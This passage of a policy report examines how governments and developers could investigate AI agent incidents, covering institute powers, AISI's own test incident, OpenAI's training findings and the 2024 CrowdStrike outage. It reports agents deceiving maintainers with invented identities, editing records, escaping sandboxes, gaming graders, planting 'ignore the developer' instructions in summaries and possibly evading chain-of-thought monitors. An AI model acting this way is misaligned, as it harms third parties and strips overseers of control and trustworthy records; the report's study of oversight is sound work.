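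The European Commission says its AI Office has more than 125 staff, but most of them do not work on AI safety. Before the office's enforcement powers took effect in August, 40 of its 140 staff did, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. On 31 July, the EU announced a new enforcement team of 38, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026), though some of the 38 may have come from the 40. A study by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

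### What they can demand

| | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain logs and documents | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | Can demand them and fine a developer that refuses |
| Question staff | If they agree | If they agree | Yes |
| Enter the premises | By invitation | By invitation | By invitation |
| Run an unreleased model | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | Can demand access to a model, but lawyers dispute whether this covers unreleased ones |
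| Keep a copy of the weights | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | No express power |

The AI Office can question staff, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). EU competition officials can inspect a company's offices without warning, but the AI Act's articles on general-purpose models don't give the AI Office a similar power.

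Relying on the developer's consent works fairly well before a release, because the developer gets expert advice and finds out about dangerous abilities early. After an incident, it has much less reason to consent, because anything the institute learns could end up in a lawsuit. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) predicted that voluntary sharing between AI companies and the US government would not be enough as the companies came to have more to lose from transparency.

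An institute that depends on developers' consent also has to consider whether they will consent again. METR relies on good relationships with developers, and Wijk and colleagues say they were conscious of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. This influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. AISI and CAISI need the same companies' permission to test future models, so they would presumably feel the same pressure.

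Other American authorities can compel a company to cooperate. The FTC has already demanded records from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the police can search an office with a warrant. Defense One (2026) reported that members of Congress, including Representative Suhas Subramanyam, signed a letter asking OpenAI to disclose more about the breach. OpenAI could ignore a letter, but it would have to answer a committee's subpoena. Each of these authorities probably has few people who can interpret a thousand agents' transcripts.

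It would be better for the FTC or a court to obtain the records and for CAISI's staff to analyse them. Confidentiality rules might hinder this, and developers might stop volunteering their models for testing if CAISI's experts took part in enforcement cases. It still seems worth trying for the most serious incidents, because otherwise the FTC would have to hire its own experts, who are scarce.

### How the AI Office has used its powers

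The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the office's security questions covered whether models run in environments they can't escape. On 9 October the office's Scientific Panel, a group of outside experts, held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

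The Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the summer's breaches, including whether they had affected any organisations in the EU. On 6 December, four and a half months after OpenAI had recognised the agents as its own, the Commission was still assessing the replies. It was preparing formal investigations of both companies that could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, which draws on Bloomberg. That pace is tolerable for deciding on a fine, but far too slow for stopping an agent or saving logs that a computer overwrites within days.

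The AI Act's exemption for research could be a bigger problem. Bloomberg's sources said the breaches could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such research. If they're right, the AI Office can investigate products thoroughly but may have to rely on voluntary cooperation to investigate internal tests, during which both companies' agents broke out.

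Employees of AI developers can also report possible violations to the office securely, and businesses that build on a developer's model have their own channel, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. A demand for documents works best when officials know what to ask for, and an engineer who had seen OpenAI's agents using Artifactory as a message board could have told them.

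### Why testing is a different job

Most of the institutes' experience comes from testing models before release. To test hacking ability, AISI builds a simulated network, called a "cyber range", and gives an agent a target such as a protected piece of data. AISI chooses the task, writes the instructions and owns the machines that record what happens. If the result is unclear, it can run the test again.

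An investigator starts with the damage and works backwards, using records that somebody else kept for other purposes. After the July breach, investigators had to find the relevant agents among tens of thousands, work out when each had acted, and ask engineers what they had rewarded in training. People don't learn from testing how to interview a nervous engineer or how to handle evidence so that a court will accept it.

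Some testing skills carry over to incident investigations. Testers know what agents' transcripts look like and have software for searching them. They also know how to rerun a model, though reruns can be expensive. AISI warned in July that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Similarly, too few reruns can miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 100, 20 reruns will miss the behaviour about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82), and investigators may wrongly conclude that the problem has gone away.

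The institutes could also help victims without needing much from the developer responsible. AISI can use some developers' models without the kind of safeguards that blocked Hugging Face's analysis in July. If its agreements allowed it to use those models for this purpose, AISI could analyse a victim's logs within hours, before anyone knew whose agent had caused the damage.

### The incident in AISI's own testing

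The AI Security Institute (AISI) has investigated at least one serious incident, because its own test caused it. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges and had run 122 tests on seven models. On the morning of 28 July 2026, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff discovered that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code (AI Security Institute, *Incident Report*, 2026).

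AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Nine days earlier, OpenAI's responders had taken five and a half hours to begin stopping their runs. AISI also cut off its staff's access to the most capable models while it worked out what had happened. Using automated scans and experts who read the transcripts, it found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, all between 25 and 28 July.

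Most of them were part of one agent's long effort to get its code accepted. The agent researched the people who maintained the project, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people messages and files to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts and files it had left behind.

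The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no real-world harm. But it admits that in several cases only an alert person, rather than a technical barrier, prevented a worse outcome.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs weren't independent, because once one agent had left accounts and instructions on GitHub, it was easier for the next to misbehave. This makes the gap weaker evidence of a difference between the models.

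AISI found several causes. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers to see what the models could really do. It hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction. It had also misconfigured some of the tasks, so that agents wrongly believed they had to go beyond the test to succeed.

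This last cause is relevant to the July breach. Cotra thought impossible tasks did more than hacking tasks to push OpenAI's agents into misbehaving. AISI agrees that near-impossible tasks probably encourage misbehavior, but some of its agents behaved the same way when they had all the instructions they needed, so an impossible task doesn't seem to be necessary. AISI could make this comparison because it had written the tasks and kept records of every run, whereas Wijk and colleagues couldn't run OpenAI's prototype.

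AISI needed surprisingly little from Anthropic and OpenAI to get this far. The two companies had supplied the models and allowed AISI to turn off the classifiers. AISI itself had the transcripts and the machines, and it employed the people who had designed the test. It needed GitHub's help to remove what the agents had left on the platform and to notify the users the agents had dealt with.

AISI is still working with both developers. It can't yet say when the main agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it thought the situation was fictional. Learning why Mythos 5 was so willing to deceive people would probably require examining how Anthropic trained it, and AISI would depend on Anthropic for that. AISI also intends to have METR review the incident independently, which is sensible because AISI has been investigating itself.

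AISI's staff did well to contain the incident in an hour, but the agents had been misbehaving for up to three days before anyone noticed. AISI had no real-time monitoring of the test, and it concedes that it should have reconsidered open internet access sooner as models became more capable. It has since promised to add real-time monitoring and tighten network controls. Governments should consider this risk when they ask for wider access to dangerous models, because each additional institute that runs them without safeguards is another place where an agent can cause an incident.

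### What one investigation takes

CAISI could afford to repeat METR and Redwood's investigation. The $400,000 of model use would take 4% of a $10 million budget. Three investigators, each paid $250,000 a year, about the most that federal pay scales allow, would cost around $60,000 for the four weeks between the first visit and publication. A small agency could manage one or two such investigations a year, though it would have to take the three people off other work without notice.

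Speed would be harder to buy. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that model use cost $4 per million tokens, so that $400,000 paid for 100 billion tokens, and that an ordinary customer could process only a hundredth of the 400 million tokens a minute that OpenAI allowed the investigators:

100 billion / 400 million = 250 minutes, or just over four hours

100 billion / 4 million = 25,000 minutes, or about 17 days

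Under the lower limit, the investigators would have had to skip most of the analysis or take far longer than their six days at OpenAI. A government could avoid asking the developer for a higher limit by running an open-weight model on its own computers. AISI is probably better placed to do this than CAISI because it has access to national supercomputers.

### Ways to build the capacity

American proposals tend to focus on testing. In *Out of Bounds*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, Mehta (2026) blames the July breach on the developers' cybersecurity and on US oversight of AI. Mehta recommends enforceable containment standards, mandatory reporting of breaches during testing and stronger mandates for evaluation, according to a summary, also titled *Out of Bounds*, from the Mexican university UDLAP. If the reporting duty also applied to training, it would have covered what OpenAI's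 staff saw in May. The containment standards might have prevented some of it.

An evaluation mandate would help an investigation less, and it would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to carry it out. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI wants CAISI to become the government's premier institution for evaluating frontier models. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) argues for compulsory vetting before release but acknowledges that CAISI's $15 million is too little to assess models systematically. If Congress required a test of every frontier model and CAISI could handle only a few at once, developers would have to wait or CAISI would have to approve some models after a quick look. A serious incident would lengthen the wait because the same people would have to investigate it.

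At a CSIS event on 24 August, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI asked for mandatory reporting backed by the ability to investigate serious incidents, more government insight into how developers use models internally, and a well-defined capability to respond.

**Hiring more staff.** Obernolte's $100 million would be ten times CAISI's share of last year's funding, though it's small compared with what developers spend on a frontier model. The usual objection is that government pay is too low. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* describes the top federal salary as a fraction of what private industry offers even average AI specialists, and says government hiring is slow. AISI has nevertheless recruited a large technical team on British public salaries, so some good people will evidently accept less money to do this work. They may be less willing to join an agency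 that could disappear, and no statute establishes CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that putting it into law would give it stability and some protection from political influence.

A government could borrow engineers for a few months from a developer, a university or a national laboratory. This is quicker than hiring, and an engineer from a rival developer would understand the systems better than almost any official. But the rival's engineer would also see trade secrets, and an engineer on loan from the company under investigation could hardly be impartial. Permanent staff can have similar ties. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, previously led OpenAI's governance team. Banning such people would leave an institute with few staff who know how developers work, so it makes more sense to keep them off cases that involve a recent employer. A U.S. Senate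 AI bill combines wider authority to hire technical experts with certifications and audits of temporary fellows.

**Governments should create a separate investigative body.** An institute that tested a model before an incident may have missed the warning signs, and would then have to investigate its own mistake. A separate body wouldn't have that conflict. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, shows how such a body could use expertise that only the manufacturer has. It lets the manufacturer's engineers help gather the facts, but excludes the company's lawyers and writes the conclusions itself. A new agency would take years to set up, and until recently it might have had too little to do. The second concern is weaker now that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all attacked outside organisations in the past year.

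**Institutes could contract outside assessors.** METR has shown that a small outside team can start work quickly. The European Commission's AI Office can already appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and members of the Commission's AI scientific panel have signed declarations of confidentiality. But few people are qualified, and most of them need developers' goodwill for their other work. It would help if the government held the contract and paid for the computing power, so that the assessors owed the developer nothing for that investigation.

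Secrecy could undermine any of these arrangements. In June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings from frontier model tests (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). An administration that can suppress test results can also suppress an incident investigation, particularly one that embarrasses a company it favours. Some details need to stay secret, but a law could require investigators to publish a report without them by a fixed date and to give victims a fuller version sooner.

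For now, the most practical choice is probably a permanent team of about a dozen people inside an existing institute. The team could sign contracts with outside experts in advance, reserve computing power, and hand a case to someone else if the institute had tested the model. It would cost far less than $100 million a year. But in Britain and the United States, it would also need a legal right to the developer's internal test records. Without that right, it could spend the first days of an incident waiting for the developer to give it access.

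## When the developer cannot explain the incident either

Even with full access to a developer's records, models and staff, a government might not get an explanation, because the developer might not have one. There are four common reasons:

- The investigators run out of time.
- Some records are missing, or the agents have altered them.
- Everyone knows what the model did, but nobody knows how training produced the behaviour.
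- An AI model wrote the explanation, and no person can check it.

Hiring more investigators would save time, but it wouldn't bring back a deleted log or show what a model learned in training.

The July breach involved all four. Wijk and colleagues left some questions open because their six days ran out. For example, some agents suspected that Hugging Face's servers were connected to the programs they had to break into, and the investigators couldn't determine whether the agents had good reason to think so. The investigators also didn't carefully check how agents tried to cheat when the agents finally had to submit an answer. Another week at OpenAI might well have settled both questions. But as Jackson and Ford pointed out, OpenAI and Anthropic were about to release new models, so an explanation that takes months may come too late to help with the next one.

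Missing records are harder to deal with. Some agents tried to make their own environments restart, which would have erased the latest part of their transcripts. The investigators saw no sign that this worked, but a successful restart could have erased the evidence.

An agent can also put something misleading in its own record. When an agent runs out of room for its full history, it writes a summary and continues from that. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that an unreleased model from OpenAI's Astra family inserted instructions into its summaries, including directions to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. An investigator who had only the later part of one of these runs could easily conclude that somebody had tampered with the agent's instructions, when the agent had written them itself.

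### What OpenAI's training rewarded

The best public evidence on how the behaviour arose comes from OpenAI, which reviewed the reasoning and outputs of millions of past runs. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It used a flaw to access the original, copied it and earned a reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site. The site had no setting for this, so the agent took full control of the machine and changed the time, which also earned a reward.

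Rewards like these make a model more likely to repeat the behaviour. OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the breach, and that agents increasingly probed their surroundings during one of them. Agents sent each other unauthorised messages about as often throughout that training, but serious cases, such as sharing data that another agent wasn't supposed to have, rose sharply. OpenAI believes agents learned to collaborate through an official tool and kept collaborating on tasks where the tool was switched off.

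So training probably did reinforce the behaviour. It's much less clear which part of the training was responsible, because OpenAI was encouraging persistence and collaboration in the same model while accidentally rewarding some of its cheating. OpenAI could separate these influences by training similar models with one influence removed and comparing the results. Its report describes no such experiment, which would be expensive for a model of this size.

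A rising trend can also mislead, because a trait may spread even if training never rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this with a very simple simulated model. The reward depended only on the quality of the model's actions, but a separate trait spread during training when the researchers made it more common among the good actions, and declined when they made it more common among the bad ones.

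The paper explains this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread in a population. In its simplest form, it is:

change in a trait's frequency = covariance of the trait with success / average success

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task. It probes its surroundings in 20 of them, and 10 of those succeed. Of the other 80, eight succeed. The average success rate is 0.18, and the covariance between probing and success is 0.10 − (0.20 × 0.18) = 0.064. If training simply copied the successful attempts, probing would rise by 0.064 / 0.18, or about 36 percentage points, from 20% to 56%. Real training moves in smaller steps but in the same direction.

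The calculation doesn't depend on why the probing attempts did better. The agents may have stolen the answers, in which case a stricter scoring program would help. But perhaps the agents were more persistent in some attempts, which made them more likely both to solve the task honestly and to probe along the way. In that case, rejecting stolen answers wouldn't stop the probing.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a way to break such changes down into the training pressures that cause them. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model tries to get a high score from whatever grades it rather than do the task its users want.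 An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggested that even very rare reward-seeking could come to dominate if the training was varied enough.

Reward-seeking would fit agents that spent days studying a scoring program, but the evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that versions of an OpenAI model from later in training sided more with their grader when its wishes conflicted with those of users or developers. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect. The effect may depend on the model's size or the details of its training. For now, reward-seeking is a plausible but unproven explanation of the breach.

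### Explanations that nobody can check

Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read the transcripts. One agent's report failed to make clear that a proposed change to Hugging Face's code was malicious, and the investigators asked another Sol agent to review the case. The second agent replied that the first report may have *overstated* how worrying the behaviour was, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators could correct both reports because they knew what had happened, but for most of the transcripts they had to accept Sol's account or leave the material out.

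A second opinion is much less useful when it comes from a copy of the first adviser. The first agent didn't explicitly describe the malice, and the second excused it because the swarm had approved. Neither appeared to be lying, but both were too lenient towards the agent they were judging. Ten more copies might have produced confident reports with the same bias.

### When AI builds the next AI

All of this gets harder as AI takes over more of the work of building AI. Models now write most of the code at the leading developers. They also generate training data, grade other models' answers and analyse incidents.

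Outsiders have only a rough idea of how much of the research is automated. In October 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. But the estimate doesn't measure the share of the work that AI does, and readers can't check it properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers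 were uncertain what to make of it.

Developers can also give models increasingly long jobs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take, is doubling about every 3.6 months. That is roughly a tenfold increase each year. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. An engineer who doubts an hour of an agent's work can redo it, but nobody will redo 27 hours of work for each of several thousand jobs.

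As a result, fewer people will know the full history of a system. Wijk and colleagues learned that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate when a researcher mentioned it. If a model had designed that part of the training, nobody might have known to mention it. The design might still be in a log, but investigators would have to know to look for it.

A fault can also pass from one model to another, for example through training data. If a model that cheats writes the example solutions for its successor, the successor may learn to cheat from examples that look fine to a human reviewer. The prototype behind most of the July attack could have influenced OpenAI's products indirectly, even though OpenAI never intended to release it. Wijk and colleagues give the example of a research model that generates training data for other models, but say their investigation did not cover whether this prototype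 would have done so. OpenAI has since promised stronger filters for AI-generated data that could pass on bad behaviour.

Grading is a less obvious route. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that traits can pass from one model to another through the scores the first gives as a judge. The experiments used harmless material such as numbers and pairs of animals, so they don't show that a willingness to hack could spread this way. But they give an investigator another possible cause to examine. Reading the scores might not reveal the problem, because each score could look reasonable on its own.

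If one faulty model writes the training tasks, grades the answers and then investigates when the next model misbehaves, it might set impossible tasks without detecting the problem, reward an agent for getting round them and describe the resulting behaviour as resourceful. Each step would seem to confirm the others. An investigator who found that three separate analyses agreed would need to know that they all came from the same model.

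### Tens of thousands of events

There are already far more events to explain than people can investigate by hand. On 26 September 2026, Mills of Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents, and that the total could grow well beyond that. The figure came from unnamed sources, and the article did not break it down by severity.

"Incident" here means any event in which a frontier model took steps, successful or not, that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as bypassing a safeguard, setting up a message board, hijacking a website or trying to avoid monitoring. Some of these events come from tests in which a company deliberately tries to make a model misbehave, and most aren't known to have harmed anyone. Under the federal guidance, the failed attempts would count at most as near misses.

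The total is less surprising given how many tests the companies run. Anthropic reported that in one set of experiments, where the task was impossible without escaping the sandbox, its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. Mills's sources said that Anthropic and other companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more.

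A large total doesn't mean there have been tens of thousands of breaches like the one at Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called that breach the most severe his company had seen, but he also admitted that OpenAI's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked", so his judgement covered only the events reviewed by then.

Reviewing 30,000 events at one hour each would take one person about 15 working years. A company could instead review a random sample. If it examined 300 events and found nothing severe, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all events were severe (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But the 30,000 events could still include almost 300 severe ones. The company therefore needs AI to sort the rest, and must rely on models to judge the misconduct of other models.

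OpenAI now sorts cases by how much investigation they need. Fried and Sabin report that it aims to disclose the simplest cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, while complex cases involving third parties take longer. This is sensible, but it means the public will probably hear last about the cases that are hardest to explain.

### Whether the tools will keep up

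Some people expect better tools to solve most of these problems, and their best evidence is chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI found that the July agents reasoned very explicitly about attempts to deceive the scoring program. The agents seemed uninterested in disguising that reasoning, although they worked hard to falsify the record of their actions. One agent supposed that its thoughts might not be logged. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may not have disguised their reasoning because OpenAI tries to avoid training on the chain of thought, so its models have had little reason to learn to hide anything there.

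Monitoring would therefore have worked well on these agents, and probably on many of the tens of thousands of other events. It would work less well on a model that knew people were reading its reasoning and wanted to mislead them, and nobody should count on the next agents making the same mistake about what gets logged.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could help because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* included experiments on small language models that tracked traits in the models' internal activity as well as in their outputs. Those experiments are far from explaining why a frontier model attacked another company. OpenAI's explanation of the breach relies on the agents' written reasoning and outputs, and its report presents no interpretability evidence. Interpretability is the tool most worth improving, but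 responders can't yet rely on it in their plans.

AI analysts have become more capable, and nobody could have investigated the breach in six days without them. But investigators also need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR recently asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding which of 1,300 transcripts changes the account of the breach seems closer to these tasks than to fixing a program whose result a computer can check. Wijk and colleagues had the same experience with Sol, and thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of its mistakes.

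METR raises the more serious objection. Its investigators acknowledged that their method would not have worked if Sol had wanted to mislead them. Earlier in the year, METR had studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report March–June 2026*, it concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. If such a group existed, copies of the same model might be searching the logs for it.

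Nobody has documented an AI analyst sabotaging an investigation, so this is still a prediction, but it deserves a lot of weight because a successful sabotage would look like a clean result. The optimists seem right that current tools can catch most of what current agents do, since those agents hide so little. But the tools provide much weaker evidence that nothing worse is happening. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry hasn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to responsibly scale at maximum speed".

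### Acting without knowing the cause

A doctor can isolate a patient before identifying the infection, and a government or developer can take at least four similar precautions with a model.

**Related models are also suspect.** When OpenAI shut down its prototype in July, it also stopped the models derived from it. A wider definition of "related" would include any model that learned from the suspect model's outputs, was graded by it, or trained on the same flawed tasks. To apply that definition, a developer would need records of which models helped make which others.

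The obvious drawback is that suspicion could spread to everything the company sells. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the breach, and so many businesses use it that withdrawing it would have done a lot of damage. A developer could reasonably suspend related internal models immediately and keep related products running under closer monitoring while it tested them. This would still miss unrelated models. Agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards, which suggests that similar training methods can produce similar behaviour.

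The developer can **return to an earlier checkpoint**. If a behaviour became more common during training, an older copy of the model may be safer. The developer loses the training since then, which can mean weeks of work and a great deal of computing power, along with any safety improvements it produced.

It can be hard to know how far to roll the model back. In the training run that OpenAI examined, unauthorised messages were about as frequent early on as they were later, although they became more serious. An earlier checkpoint from that run might have shared fewer secrets but would probably have sent as many messages. Some of the behaviour was also older than the prototype, since another agent had attacked the Artifactory server more than a month before OpenAI began training the prototype. If the developer resumes training with the same tasks and rewards, the problem may return.

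**Investigators could use an analyst model from another developer.** Such a model is less likely to share the blind spots of the model under investigation or to be biased in its favor. Investigators could give both companies' models the same transcripts and spend their own limited time on the cases where the two readings differ. A full second reading might double the $400,000 bill for an investigation like the one in July.

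Finding a suitable outside model may be a bigger problem than money. A developer won't want to send its transcripts to a competitor, and an open-weight model run on its own machines might be weaker than the model under investigation. METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes experiments in which one model monitored another for signs that it was secretly pursuing a second task. The monitor's accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. A weaker outside model is still a useful check on a stronger internal one, but investigators shouldn't treat its failure to flag anything as proof that nothing is wrong.

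**Developers can set limits according to what the model has done.** A developer doesn't need to understand a model's motives to take away its network access after it has reached a forbidden system. OpenAI plans something like this for training, with thresholds for whether to contain a problem immediately, correct it during the run or wait until the next run. The July evidence suggests other limits too, because agents with long runs or unsolved tasks were the most likely to join the message board. A developer could shorten the runs and remove those tasks without knowing whether persistence, reward-seeking or something else caused the behavior.

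Such limits make tests less informative. Short runs can understate what a model can do, and unsolved tasks that are possible may be the best way to detect a big jump in ability. Limits based on past behaviour also don't prevent a trick no model has tried yet. Even so, they are probably the best place to start, because a developer can impose them within hours and relax them one at a time as it learns more. The main drawback is slower research, which is easier to accept than shutting down a product that hospitals use.

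## Recovery that waits on the vendor: the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, the security company that OpenAI's lawyers hired two years later, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals couldn't keep appointments and some emergency call centres stopped working, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* (2024). The failure was much simpler than the breach of Hugging Face, but it shows that a company can know the cause of an incident long before the incident ends. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in little more than an hour and understood what had gone wrong within a day. Some customers were still repairing their computers more than a week later.

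### Twenty-one fields, twenty values

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, monitors computers for attacks and tries to block them. Its sensor, the software that runs on each customer's machine, includes a driver in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system.

Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that security companies have good reasons to run code in the kernel. A driver there can monitor every program that starts and every file that changes. It can also load before malware does, and it is hard for an intruder to switch off. The drawback is that a failure in the kernel crashes the whole machine, whereas Windows can restart an ordinary program that fails.

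CrowdStrike updates Falcon in two ways. It tests each new version of the sensor at length and releases it in stages, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Hackers change their methods faster than CrowdStrike can release new versions this way, so it also sends out small data files with new rules for spotting attacks. In July 2024 it didn't release these files in stages, and customers had much less control over them.

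CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when the company added a new type of rule. Its engineers defined this type with 21 fields, but the code on customers' machines supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed the mismatch for months because the 21st field accepted anything in every test and in the first four rules of this type that CrowdStrike released, so the code never had to look up a 21st value.

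On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required something specific in the 21st field. The sensor tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20 and read memory beyond the end of the list. When an invalid read happens in the kernel, Windows stops the machine and shows a blue error screen.

Two fairly ordinary checks would have prevented the crash. CrowdStrike ran a program that checked new rules before release, but its engineers had written that program assuming the sensor would supply 21 values. The sensor also didn't check that the item it was about to read was in the list. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to a small group of machines first, it would probably have crashed only those.

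### From 78 minutes to eleven days

The times below come mostly from CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). The account of the government's role comes from *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024), a running log by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US government networks and critical infrastructure.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
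|---|---|
| 19 July, 04:09 | CrowdStrike releases the update |
| 19 July, 05:27 | CrowdStrike withdraws it |
| 19 July, 15:30 | CISA publishes its first alert |
| 20 July | CrowdStrike says it understands how the fault occurred |
| By 21 July | Microsoft releases a repair tool that runs from a USB drive |
| 22 to 23 July | CrowdStrike introduces an automatic repair that works on some machines |
| 24 July | More than 97% of Windows sensors are online |
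| 29 July | About 99% are online |
| 6 August | CrowdStrike publishes its full explanation |

The number of sensors online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so 99% is as close to a full recovery as this measure can show. The 97% overstates the recovery among machines that crashed, because it is a share of all CrowdStrike's Windows sensors, including those that never crashed. If the company had 25 million sensors (a hypothetical number), the missing 3% would be 750,000 machines, or about 9% of those that crashed.

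Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the outage affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total. The damage was widespread because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

### Diagnosis

CrowdStrike made the diagnosis, but outsiders could check much of it. When Windows crashes, it can save a record of what was in memory. Some customers send these records to Microsoft automatically, and Microsoft found the same invalid read by CrowdStrike's driver in records from around the world. Microsoft used free tools and published its steps, so any customer with a crash record could repeat them. Microsoft also sells security software that competes with CrowdStrike's Falcon, so it had no obvious reason to protect CrowdStrike.

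Microsoft didn't work out how the new file had led to the invalid read, and said that doing so would take further debugging. CrowdStrike's engineers, who had the source code, found the mismatch between 21 fields and 20 values. CrowdStrike also hired two outside companies to review the code.

Government agencies contributed very little to the diagnosis. In its first alert, CISA attributed the outage to the update and ruled out a cyberattack, but it relied on CrowdStrike for both points. CISA could in principle have examined crash records from government computers, as Microsoft did with its customers' records. An independent finding that nobody had attacked the United States would have been useful that morning, though it wouldn't have brought any computers back sooner.

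### Withdrawal

Only CrowdStrike could withdraw the file. Once it had done so, computers that came online afterwards were safe.

A government with the power to order the update withdrawn would have had 78 minutes, starting just after midnight in Washington, to act before CrowdStrike did. CISA published its alert ten hours after CrowdStrike withdrew the update. An agency is unlikely to act faster than a company that is watching its own customers' machines crash, as long as the company wants to stop the crashes.

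### Repair

Withdrawing the file did not fix computers that had already crashed, because the sensor loaded the file again early in each restart. CrowdStrike advised customers to restart the machine so that it might download the corrected file before crashing again. It recommended using a network cable, since a wired machine gets online faster than one on Wi-Fi. The Congressional Research Service reported that this was enough for most customers.

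For the rest, somebody had to start each machine in Windows' safe mode and delete the file by hand, as GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* described. Many companies encrypt their disks with BitLocker, a Windows feature, so their staff might also need a separate recovery key for each machine. A company whose keys were on a crashed server had to repair that server first.

No vendor had enough people to do this for its customers. Suppose that a quarter of the 8.5 million machines needed 15 minutes of somebody's time:

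8,500,000 × 0.25 × 0.25 hours ≈ 530,000 hours

Microsoft (2024) says it engaged more than 5,000 support engineers. Working eight hours a day, they would have taken about 13 days to do the job without help, even if no one had to travel. Customers' own staff therefore did most of the work, using instructions and tools from CrowdStrike and Microsoft.

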